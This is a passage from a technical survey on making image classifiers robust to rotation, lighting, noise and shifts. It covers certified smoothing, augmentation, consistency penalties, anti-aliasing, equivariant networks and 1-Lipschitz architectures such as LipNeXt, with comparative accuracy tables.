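Rotating a picture by 15° twice does not give quite the same result as rotating it by 30° once, because each rotation blends neighbouring pixels and blurs fine detail. As a result, the classifier's average output over random angles for an already rotated picture is not simply a shifted version of the average for the original, so the argument used for brightness fails for rotation.

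Fischer and colleagues keep the random angles but also account for the difference between rotating a picture twice and rotating it once by the total angle. They bound the pixel distance between the two results, then smooth the inner classifier with pixel noise to make it robust to errors of that size. In one ImageNet setting, the error bound was 0.95 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is stronger than the harshest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. For a certified radius of 0.95, the inner classifier must give the same answer on at least 97% of the noisy copies.

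With this noise, the underlying ImageNet classifier was only 38% accurate, and Fischer and colleagues certified 12% of the pictures for rotations of up to 30°. Estimating the error separately for each picture and using more random angles raised the share to 16%, but took several minutes per picture. These certificates also cover only attackers who choose their rotations at random, because calculating the largest error over all angles took too long for pictures of this size and the program tried ten random angles instead.

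Li and colleagues drop the random angles for rotation and use only pixel noise:

1. Rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles.
2. Use noisy copies of each rotated picture to compute a certified radius in pixel distance.
3. Bound the distance from a rotation by any angle in the range to the nearest of these pictures.
4. If that distance is less than the smallest certified radius, the label holds at every angle.

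The third step needs a Lipschitz constant, but only for the distance between rotated pictures, and they derive a formula for it. They then measure distances on a second, finer grid of angles, which requires no runs of the network. On CIFAR-10 they used 556 angles, with 200 finer steps between neighbours. Over a 20° range, the 556 angles would be 0.036° apart. Each of these angles can require up to 10,000 noisy copies, although the program usually stops much earlier.

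Their certificates hold for any rotation in the range, not only randomly chosen ones. The table compares them, on 500 ImageNet pictures, with accuracy under attacks that search for harmful settings. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

| Allowed change | Ordinary network, attacked | Smoothed network, attacked | Smoothed network, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
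| Brightness, up to 0.4 either way | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Contrast and brightness, up to 40% each | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |
| Rotation, up to 30° either way | 37.0% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| Scaling, up to 30% either way | 49.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |

For brightness, the certified share is within half a percentage point of the share still classified correctly under attack, so the proof is nearly tight. The ordinary network's 18.4% looks surprisingly low beside the small losses that Mehrbod and colleagues measured, but these attacks also darken the picture and use the worst setting for each one.

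The smoothed network was hardly more accurate than the ordinary one under rotation, and it was 13 points less accurate under scaling. The pixel noise is a likely reason, because it hides detail that the classifier needs even in unrotated, unscaled images. On CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the certified share for rotations of up to 30° was 63.6%.

Smoothing over the angle alone may help in practice, even without a proof. Fischer and colleagues averaged an ordinary ImageNet network's predictions over 1,000 random rotations, ignoring the interpolation error. On pictures that an attacker rotated by the worst of 100 random angles, accuracy rose from 56% to 76%, the same as the network's accuracy on clean pictures. However, the attacker chose those angles to fool the original network, and angles chosen against the smoothed classifier could lower accuracy more.

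## Which changes to data, training and architecture reduce sensitivity?

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier less sensitive by running it on many altered copies of each picture, which is too slow for many uses. Most other methods change the classifier before it is used, by adding altered pictures to the training set, penalising the network for changing its answer when a picture is altered, or rearranging its layers. Except for exact symmetry under quarter turns, these methods offer no mathematical guarantee, so the evidence for them is measured accuracy.

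### Training on altered pictures

Data augmentation replaces a training picture x with a randomly altered copy T_t(x) and keeps the label. The network learns to do well on average over the range of t used in training, but little in its training pushes it to do well outside that range.

Augmenting training data to protect against one kind of change can reduce accuracy under another. Yin and colleagues found that training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy under fine-grained corruptions, such as noise, but reduced it under coarse ones, such as fog and contrast loss. A plausible reason is that noise hides fine detail, so the network learns to rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken.

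The usual response is to train on a mix of many image edits. The well-known AugMix recipe passes each picture through several short random chains of simple edits, blends the results with the original, and trains the network to make similar predictions for the different versions. Current training recipes often include their own mix. For example, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, train with a combination of colour changes, rotations of up to 30°, erased patches and blends of two pictures.

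Training on stylised pictures, which keep an object's layout but replace its surface, is meant to reduce sensitivity to altered texture. Geirhos and colleagues found that it made ResNet-50 rely mainly on shape and improved its robustness to noise. Other networks that relied more on shape were usually less robust to noise, so reliance on shape may not explain the improvement. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was lower when the training set contained only stylised pictures.

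### Learning the change first

A program can brighten or rotate a picture by formula, but there is no simple formula for turning a photograph taken at dusk into one taken at noon. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020), which also forms a chapter of a thesis by Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, learns the change from examples:

1. Collect pictures under both conditions, such as dark and bright house numbers. They need no labels, and no object has to appear in both sets.
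2. Train an image generator G(x, δ) that redraws a picture x under the new condition. The setting δ, a short list of numbers, controls how the result looks.
3. Freeze the generator and train the classifier on labelled pictures and their redrawn versions.

The goal of the last step is to find the weights w that minimise

average over (x, y) of max_δ loss(G(x, δ), y; w),

so the network trains on the most harmful setting of δ for each picture. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly. One variant tries several random settings and keeps the worst, another follows the gradient with respect to δ, and a simpler one trains on all the random settings without choosing among them.

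The table shows accuracy on bright or high-contrast pictures for classifiers whose labelled training pictures were all dark or low-contrast. The "pixel attacks" column is for networks trained against small worst-case changes to individual pixels.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Pixel attacks | Worst random setting | All random settings | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, brightness | 30.5% | 36.2% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 52.2% |
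| House numbers, contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 55.2% |
| Road signs, brightness | 40.3% | 34.7% | 50.4% | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| Road signs, contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 55.1% |

The 40-point gain on bright house numbers is relative to ordinary training, which never used the unlabelled bright pictures that the generator had learned from. A fairer comparison is with a domain-adaptation method that used the same pictures. It reached 60.1%, about 11 points lower than the result with the generator. On the other three tests, domain adaptation did worse than ordinary training.

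Gradient search did best on one test and worst of the three variants on the others. Robey reports a similar weakness when models trained on medium-brightness images were tested at all brightness levels. The two random variants gained up to about 10%, while gradient search fell about 10% behind the baselines. Gradient search may be getting stuck at local maxima of the error, as it did with rotations for Engstrom and colleagues.

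A generator can help with images beyond those it learned from. One that learned to darken road signs in one dataset raised accuracy on dark signs in another from 47.6% to 73.0%. In a test on ImageNet-C, a separate generator learned each corruption from ten classes, and ResNet-50 classifiers were trained on 50 other classes. With the matching generator, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% under brightness changes and from 41.1% to 50.0% under contrast changes. The method still requires knowing which change to expect and having images of it.

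The same ImageNet-C test includes a competing method, AugMix, which scored about 1% under snow, contrast and brightness changes. Guessing among 50 classes would give 2%, so something probably went wrong in those runs, and they don't show how well AugMix works.

### Penalising a change of answer

Augmentation rewards the right label on the rotated picture but never compares the answer with the one for the original. Consistency training adds that comparison. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, minimise

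loss(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)),

where x′ is a rotated and shifted copy of x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their most successful choice of D was generally the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of softmax percentages,

D(p, q) = Σ p_j · log(p_j / q_j),

which is zero only when the two are identical. If the network gives the original picture 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", but the rotated copy 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31.

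To find a harmful copy, the program draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift and keeps the one with the largest penalty. This "worst of ten" search takes much less computation than the full grid used for testing, which covers 775 combinations of rotation (up to 30°) and shift (up to 3 pixels). The results are for CIFAR-10. The first five rows use a ResNet-32, and the last two use a CNN built to be equivariant to quarter turns and reflections.

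| Training | Clean pictures | Worst setting on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| One random rotation and shift | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| One random rotation and shift, with penalty | 89.5% | 73.2% |
| Worst of ten | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Equivariant CNN, ordinary | 93.4% | 16.9% |
| Equivariant CNN, random rotations | 93.1% | 71.6% |

The penalty improved random augmentation by 15 points, making it slightly better than the worst-of-ten search without a penalty, with a fraction of the computation. Combining the search with the penalty did better still. Drawing 20 copies instead of ten brought little improvement and took about three times as long. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its results on the test grid, so the gains may be slightly overstated, but the penalty helped over a wide range of λ values.

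Gradient search is poor at finding the rotations that fool a trained network, but it worked well for training. With a similar penalty, its worst-case result was 78.9%, the highest in the main comparison. During training, the search evidently doesn't have to find the most harmful angle every time, as long as it keeps finding harmful ones.

Worst-of-ten training with the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10. On house numbers, it raised clean accuracy from 95.5% to 96.1% and worst-case accuracy from 18.9% to 92.7%. Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, requiring consistent predictions does not reduce accuracy if all rotated versions of a picture have the same label. Real training sets are limited, though, and a network trained on upright photographs can gain accuracy by using orientation as evidence of the label. House numbers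 already appear at various slants, so the network loses less accuracy by ignoring orientation.

Another version of the penalty uses the squared distance between the two score vectors, ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂². It did almost as well, with 77.1% on the CIFAR-10 grid. This is the squared numerator of the Lipschitz ratio, but the penalty applies only to changes that a rotation or shift can produce. It therefore lowers the parameter slope without requiring the network to be flat in every other direction. Because it acts only on the training pictures and the sampled angles, it does not give an upper bound on the slope. Networks with 1-Lipschitz layers instead limit the slope in all directions by design.

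### Blurring before downsampling

Aliasing makes a CNN's output depend on exactly where the sampling grid falls, so a natural fix is to remove the detail that is too fine for the next grid. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, did this without giving up max pooling, by separating it into two operations:

1. Take the maximum of every pair of neighbouring values. For the repeating signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, this gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
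2. Keep every second value. This gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but moving the signal by one position gives 1, 1, 1, 1.

The output of the first operation shifts with the signal, so only the second causes the sensitivity to shifts. Zhang put a blur between them, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which differ by at most 0.25 instead of 1. The same blur works after a convolution that skips positions.

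Zhang measured how often ResNet-50 gave two shifted copies of a picture the same label. Adding the strongest of three blurs to the network raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The blurs add no trainable weights, and they also raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The accuracy gain surprised Zhang because blurring discards information.

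The benefit extends somewhat beyond shifts. The average error on ImageNet-C fell from 60.6% to 58.1%, with larger gains under noise and other fine-grained corruptions than under coarse ones. On the short sequences of ImageNet-P, which include rotation, brightness and noise, the predicted label changed between frames 6.9% of the time, down from 7.9%. These improvements are modest, so aliasing is not the main reason why noise and lighting changes cause errors.

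Augmentation can achieve much of the same effect for shifts. On CIFAR-10, an older CNN called VGG gave two shifted copies of a picture the same label 88.1% of the time. This rose to 96.6% with training on shifted pictures, 96.3% with a blur alone, and 98.4% with both. When Gruver and colleagues compared trained networks, they also found that better training helped more than a filter.

Vision transformers need more extensive changes because the patch grid, the activation functions and attention can all break shift equivariance. *Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* (2021) added low-pass filters to existing designs and improved clean accuracy on ImageNet. *Alias-Free ViT* changes all three parts. It replaces the single step that cuts out patches with several convolutions, each followed by a filter. It temporarily enlarges the grid around each activation function so that the grid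 can represent the fine detail the function adds. Its attention compares channels instead of patches, and each comparison is a sum over all positions, which stays the same when the whole picture moves.

The table gives results for XCiT-Small, a transformer. The intermediate version corrects only whole-pixel shifts. "Worst shift" is the accuracy under the most harmful shift of up to 3 pixels, tested in half-pixel steps.

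| Version | Clean accuracy | Same label after a half-pixel shift | Worst shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.0% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Whole-pixel correction | 81.3% | 94.0% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.4% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

The alias-free version nearly eliminated sensitivity to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the picture reappear on the other. It lost almost no accuracy but took seven times as long to train. Under more realistic shifts, where part of the scene leaves the frame, it still did better than the other transformers tested. These results don't show how it responds to rotation, lighting or noise.

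*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) reduces sensitivity without retraining, by running the trained network several times with the patch grid in different positions and averaging the outputs. It targets per-pixel prediction rather than classification, and each extra grid position requires another run.

### Building in rotation

A rotation-equivariant network keeps several versions of each feature, one per orientation. For quarter turns there are four, x₀ to x₃, and a layer combines them by

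y_r = Σ_s W_(s−r) x_s,

with the index s − r counted modulo 4. The weight depends only on the difference between two orientations. If the picture turns by 90°, x₀ moves to the place of x₁, x₁ to that of x₂ and so on, and the outputs y_r change places in the same way. Averaging the four at the end gives scores that a quarter turn cannot change. Quarter turns are convenient because they need no interpolation.

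The cleanest comparison of this approach with augmentation uses VMamba, which is a state-space model rather than a CNN or vision transformer. VMamba reads the patches of a picture one after another along four paths and updates a running summary at each step. Zhao and colleagues trained the standard version and an equivariant version on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while varying only the range of random rotation in the training pictures.

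| Rotation in training | Standard, upright pictures | Standard, turned 90° | Standard, turned 180° | Equivariant, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.96% | 76.44% | 74.86% | 88.54% |
| Up to 30° | 87.80% | 77.82% | 75.72% | 88.58% |
| Up to 120° | 86.52% | 84.20% | 79.12% | 88.44% |
| Up to 180° | 86.50% | 85.34% | 85.18% | 88.48% |

Full rotation augmentation removed most of the standard network's sensitivity to quarter turns but lowered accuracy on upright pictures by 1.5 points. Augmentation of up to 30° hardly lowered upright accuracy, but it barely helped with upside-down pictures, which were far outside the training range. The equivariant network did well whether or not the training pictures were rotated. Its lead of 0.58 points without augmentation amounts to only 29 of the 5,000 test pictures, so the evidence that built-in symmetry did no harm is firmer than the evidence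 that it helped. The equivariant network also has a third as many parameters as the standard one, although it runs about 1.2 times slower.

Exact symmetry alone does not produce this accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier that runs a smaller standard VMamba on all four quarter turns of an image and averages the results. This classifier is just as insensitive to quarter turns, but it scored only 84.5% with the same amount of computation.

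*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) ran a similar test on a CNN, ConvNeXt-Small, using nine datasets that ranged from pet breeds to tissue slides. Trained from scratch, the standard network averaged 57.3% on unrotated pictures. Training with random quarter turns lowered this to 49.5%, a much larger loss than VMamba's. The equivariant version averaged 67.5%.

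Augmentation lowered accuracy by 15 points on household objects and 13 on aircraft, but by only 0.7 on tissue slides and 0.5 on food. Tissue slides have no natural top, which probably explains part of the difference, but the datasets with the smallest drops were also the largest. Small rotations are evidently much easier to learn than quarter turns, since random rotations of up to 30° lowered accuracy on pet photographs by just 0.3 points, compared with 9.1 for quarter turns.

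The equivariant ConvNeXt that scored 67.5% passes the four orientations to its final layer separately, so that layer can still give a turned picture a different label. A version whose answer provably cannot change under quarter turns averaged 62.5%, which is still better than the standard network. Hölzl and colleagues estimate that the advantage over the standard network shrinks by almost 10 points for each tenfold increase in training pictures and vanishes at about 267,000 pictures. After pretraining on ImageNet, the standard network led by 2.8 points.

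For vision transformers, *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) gives the same position encoding to all positions that a quarter turn can exchange, and makes the other layers equivariant too. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 74.28% to 74.41% for a tiny ViT and from 80.99% to 82.07% for Swin-Tiny. The design therefore did not reduce accuracy at this scale, but accuracy on upright pictures does not measure how much it reduces sensitivity to rotation.

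*REViT* (2026) is a closer parallel to the VMamba test, though it covers only small images of rotated digits. A plain ViT scored 81.25% without rotation augmentation and 91.67% with it, still below equivariant networks of similar size. The small model and dataset may explain part of that gap. The large transformer that Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned on rotated digits reached almost 99% with no built-in symmetry.

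Building in symmetry under quarter turns does not guarantee robustness to a 10° tilt. The equivariant CNN in the comparison by Yang and colleagues scored only 16.9% under the worst small rotation and shift until its training included random rotations. Zhao and colleagues found that equivariant VMamba beats the standard version at angles between the quarter turns, although its equivariance is not exact there. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) adds an adjustable degree of symmetry to already trained networks. This improved accuracy and consistency on ImageNet, but performance generally fell as the angles grew, and the image corners prevented perfect invariance.

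### Does resistance to pixel attacks carry over?

Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each training picture, within a small limit per pixel value, and trains on the changed picture. This reduces the slope in the directions that attacks use, but it may help little with everyday changes, because they are often much larger than the limit. A common limit, which Robey uses for CIFAR-10, is 8 grey levels. The mildest brightness setting of ImageNet-C adds about 25, and a small rotation can change a pixel at a sharp edge by more than 100.

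**Lighting.** Adversarial training did not consistently improve accuracy under lighting changes in the table of house numbers and road signs. It raised accuracy by 5.7 points on bright house numbers but lowered it by 5.6 points on bright road signs. Across all seven shifts in that comparison, which also included snow, haze and rain, it helped on three and hurt on four.

**Rotation.** Engstrom and colleagues found almost no benefit on CIFAR-10 and considerable harm on handwritten digits. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that training on harmful rotations raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 60 points.

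**Noise.** Adversarial training at least partly reduces sensitivity to noise. Yin and colleagues found that it improved accuracy under noise and other fine-grained corruptions but reduced it under fog and contrast loss. Training with Gaussian noise had the same trade-off. Both methods train the network to ignore fine patterns.

The direct tests on lighting and rotation date from 2017 to 2020, and most used small networks, so they are weak evidence about today's large, adversarially trained transformers. More recent work bears on the question only indirectly. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50s on ImageNet pictures, half of them overlaid with semi-transparent geometric masks. The networks then resisted masks with a different structure, but not masks in new colours. Kim, Lee and colleagues found in 2026 that adversarially trained networks had no significantly greater preference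 for shape over texture.

In Robey's experiments with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, putting more weight on robustness to pixel attacks also lowered accuracy on clean images. That is a poor tradeoff for someone concerned only with lighting or rotation.

### Choosing a method for each kind of change

| Expected change | Best-supported choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightness or contrast | Normalise each picture separately, or vary both in training | Normalising can remove useful evidence |
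| New lighting conditions | Learn the change from unlabelled pictures, then train on it | Needs pictures of the new conditions |
| Rotation up to about 30° | Train on the worst of several rotations, with a consistency penalty | Slower training, sometimes 1 or 2 points of clean accuracy |
| Any rotation, with little training data | Equivariant network, plus random rotations | Exact only at quarter turns |
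| Small shifts | Blur before downsampling | Small gain in CNNs, very slow training in a fully alias-free ViT |
| Added noise | Train with noise, and use average pooling in CNNs | Noise training can increase errors under low contrast |
| Altered surface texture | Add stylised pictures to the training set | Lower accuracy on ordinary pictures if the set contains only stylised ones |

The case for an equivariant network is weak when training data is plentiful and the photographs have a right way up. A standard network trained with mild rotation augmentation and a consistency penalty is simpler and can still use orientation to classify images. The case is stronger for a dataset of a few thousand microscope slides or satellite pictures, where orientation means little and labels are expensive.

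Someone who can't predict how the images will change should start with a large pretrained network and a broad mixture of augmentations, then test each kind of change separately, because average accuracy over many corruptions can rise while accuracy under one of them falls. For example, adding noise during training can lower accuracy under contrast changes even as the average improves.

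## Can a network be built so that the Lipschitz assumption holds usefully?

Training on altered pictures can lower a classifier's sensitivity, but it guarantees nothing about untested changes. A 1-Lipschitz network has a proven limit on its sensitivity, because its designers keep the Lipschitz constant of every layer at 1 or below, which makes the constant of the whole network at most 1. The best such network for ImageNet certifies 41% of the test pictures, but only within distances far smaller than those produced by everyday lighting changes.

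### Three ways to keep a layer's constant at 1

The layer-product bound is loose mainly because consecutive layers rarely amplify the same direction most. Orthogonal matrices remove this weakness because they amplify every direction equally. An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. A matrix that shrinks vectors would also keep the Lipschitz constant at or below 1, but differences between images would fade. If each of 32 layers shrinks a difference by 10%, only about 3% of it remains.

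Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether the designer imposes the Lipschitz constraint in the training loss, the layer's formula or the optimiser.

Adding the penalty (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss pushes W towards orthogonality. The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal. With β = 1/2 and a step size of 1/2, one gradient step on the penalty turns each singular value s of W into s(3 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 over four steps. During training there is time for only a few such steps after each update, and the classification loss keeps moving W away from orthogonality. The layer's Lipschitz constant therefore ends up near 1 but is not guaranteed to stay below it.

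Parameterisation computes the matrix from freely adjustable numbers, using a formula that can only produce allowed matrices. A well-known choice is the matrix exponential, which works like this for a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

1. Training adjusts a table θ with rows (0.2, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.5).
2. Subtracting the transpose gives θ − θᵀ, with rows (0, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0).
3. The exponential of that table has rows (cos 0.6, sin 0.6) and (−sin 0.6, cos 0.6), or about (0.825, 0.565) and (−0.565, 0.825). This is a rotation.
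4. The layer turns the input (3, 4) into (4.73, 1.61). Both vectors have length 5.

The result is a rotation whatever values θ takes during training, and the same construction gives an orthogonal matrix of any size. However, the program has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it at every training step.

The remaining approach starts from an orthogonal matrix. At each step, the optimiser multiplies it by a small rotation in a direction set by the gradient. The matrix stays orthogonal, and the network itself needs no special formula. Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolution filters.

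The layers between the matrices must not stretch differences either. ReLU meets this condition, but it loses part of the signal by setting negative values to zero. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort pairs of values, turning (1, 3) into (3, 1), which changes the order of the values but not the length of the vector.

In practice, rounding can push the constant slightly above 1. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) measured a deviation of at most 0.000025 in its networks, which hardly affects a certified radius. Faulty software is more dangerous. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of a well-known certifier whose flaws let it certify 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that distance could fool the network.

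### Why training must also enlarge the margin

A network that gives every class the same score is 1-Lipschitz but can't distinguish between classes. With L fixed at 1, the certified radius is M(x)/√2, where M(x) is the margin. A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its margins by scaling up its weights, so training has to move the decision boundaries away from the training pictures.

The simplest suitable loss for a target radius ε is

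max(0, √2 · ε − M(x)).

For ε = 1 the required margin is 1.41, so a correctly labelled picture with a margin of 1.0 still adds 0.41 to the loss, while one with a margin of 2 adds nothing. A loss called EMMA refines this by setting the required margin separately for each rival class, so that training concentrates on the rivals that are close. *LiST* (2026) describes a method that changes L from epoch to epoch, giving each of 18 layers a constant of L^(1/18). A larger L changes how strongly a given picture affects the loss, but doesn't by itself lengthen the radius.

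More training data raises certified robust accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, adding generated images has raised it by up to 8 points, and each doubling of the training set adds about 5 points on CIFAR-10.

### LipNeXt

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to networks with one and two billion parameters. They began with a theorem about convolutions that apply one filter to one channel and wrap around at the picture's edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. A filter like that does nothing except move the picture (and possibly flip its sign), so Hu and colleagues replaced convolutions with shifts. One block works as follows:

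1. Add a learned position code. It is the same for every picture, so it cancels when one picture is subtracted from another.
2. Multiply the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move a sixteenth of the channels one position up, and equal shares down, left and right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
4. Multiply by Rᵀ and by a further orthogonal matrix M, and add a bias.
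5. Replace three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two pictures. The shifts let the network combine neighbouring positions, and without them, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel also lowered accuracy, to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where things were.

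Hu and colleagues updated the matrices by small rotations, computing only the first few terms of the exponential series to save time. In the two-by-two case, the shortest version of the series stretches vectors by at most two parts in ten million per step. Ten thousand such errors could still add up to 0.2%, so the program restores exact orthogonality after each pass over the data. Training also uses a low-precision number format, so the certificate depends on the arithmetic of the whole program, as Brau and colleagues point out.

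The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier families of 1-Lipschitz CNNs on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, so each radius has its own clean accuracy. The radius 36/255 is about 0.14.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
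| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| BRONet, with generated pictures | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt has a substantial lead of 8 points over LiResNet, but it is also about 40 times larger, so it is unclear from the table how much of the gain comes from the design and how much from size. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads the BRONet trained with generated pictures by only half a point. On CIFAR-10, where models of similar size can be compared, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 71.2% at 36/255, against 70.6% for a BRONet with 68 million. The design's main advantage is probably that it scales well. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, each time the network was widened to double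 its parameters, certified accuracy at radius 1 rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points, and the gains had not levelled off at one billion parameters.

Constraining a network's Lipschitz constant greatly reduces its accuracy on clean images. An unconstrained ResNet-50 with 26 million parameters classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. The largest LipNeXt classifies 57.0% correctly, or 41.0% when trained for the larger radius.

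Results are much better on small images. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 81.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

### Attempts on transformers

Kim and colleagues proved that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded space, so a certified transformer needs a different mechanism. They proposed comparing tokens by squared distance instead of by dot product. The resulting constant doesn't depend on the length of the token vectors, but Luo and colleagues note that the bound still grows with the number of tokens, n, roughly like √n · log n.

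Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, replaced every troublesome part of a transformer. Their normalisation subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread, their attention compares tokens that the network has first scaled to about unit length, and a small factor such as 0.1 weakens each residual branch. Versions of this network reached 82.7% and 83.5% on ImageNet, far above LipNeXt. However, the bound for one attention layer contains the term

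2N(N − 1) · ντ‖W_K‖₂ / √ε,

where N is the number of tokens, ν and τ are scaling factors, W_K is a weight matrix and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. For 196 tokens, with every other quantity equal to 1, this is already 76,440, and a realistic ε makes it larger. Qi and colleagues wanted stable training, for which they enforced the constraint only at the start. They did not aim to certify anything.

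*CertViT* describes a method that takes a pretrained transformer with distance-based attention and alternately lowers its Lipschitz bound and repairs its accuracy. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, kept the general layout of a transformer but replaced attention with shifts, as LipNeXt does. Their comparison at radius 36/255 includes an improved LiResNet:

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, certified |
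|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT (attention) | 75.1% | 33.1% | 36.3% | 2.3% |
| LipShiFT (shifts) | 73.6% | 65.2% | 36.2% | 28.1% |
| Improved LiResNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 78.1% | 48.4% | 37.0% |

The LipShiFT certificates call for some caution because Menon and colleagues multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by 1 − p at test time, where p is the share of units that dropout switches off during training. Standard dropout does nothing at test time, so the smaller constant may not be a true upper bound.

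Researchers have also designed attention that is 1-Lipschitz in a strict sense. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) tested one version on language tasks. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention output from the token instead of adding it:

x − η · Σ p_j A y_j,

where the y_j are the other tokens, A is a weight matrix and p_j are the attention weights. The attention output is the gradient of a convex function, so for a small enough η the update moves a token downhill without overshooting. The condition is η ≤ 2 / max ‖A y_j‖². Take A = 1 and the tokens 0, a and −a, the arrangement that made ordinary attention arbitrarily steep. The slope of the attention output at the token 0 is 2a²/3, but η is at most 2/a², so the slope of the whole update stays between −1/3 and 1 for any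 a.

This guarantee covers changes to one token while the others stay fixed. Brightening or rotating a picture changes every token at once, and the Lipschitz constant for changes to the other tokens is finite but not 1. Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that the largest ‖A y_j‖ may be hard to compute in practice.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. LipShiFT comes closest, at the same radius but with lower accuracy, and it contains no attention.

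### How much change do the certificates cover?

A shift of one grey level moves a 224-by-224 colour picture a distance of 1.52, which is more than either of LipNeXt's ImageNet radii at that size. The table converts the radii into everyday changes. The rotation row assumes, as in the earlier example, that one degree moves the picture a distance of about 31.

| Change to a 224 × 224 picture | Largest amount within 36/255 | Largest amount within 1 |
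|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 0.09 grey levels | 0.66 grey levels |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.09 grey levels | 0.66 grey levels |
| Rotation | 0.005° | 0.03° |

Even saving a picture as an 8-bit file typically moves it about 0.44, because of rounding. That is three times the smaller radius.

Hu and colleagues don't state the resolution or pixel scale of their ImageNet inputs, but the conclusion hardly depends on either. Shifting every pixel by one grey level moves a picture n pixels wide by n√3/255, which exceeds 1 for any picture wider than 147 pixels and 36/255 for any wider than 20. If the radii refer to normalised pixel values, they are even smaller on the scale from 0 to 1.

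On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide, changing every pixel by one grey level moves the picture a distance of 0.22. The largest radius in the usual tests, 108/255 or 0.42, covers a change of one grey level but not two, and the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of pictures at that radius. Real corruptions are much larger. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) lists the average distances for CIFAR-10-C, the small-picture counterpart of ImageNet-C. From the mildest severity to the harshest, they rise from 2.26 to 12.95 for brightness, from 2.80 to 9.51 for contrast and from 2.19 to 5.34 for Gaussian noise.

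### Accuracy beyond the certified radius

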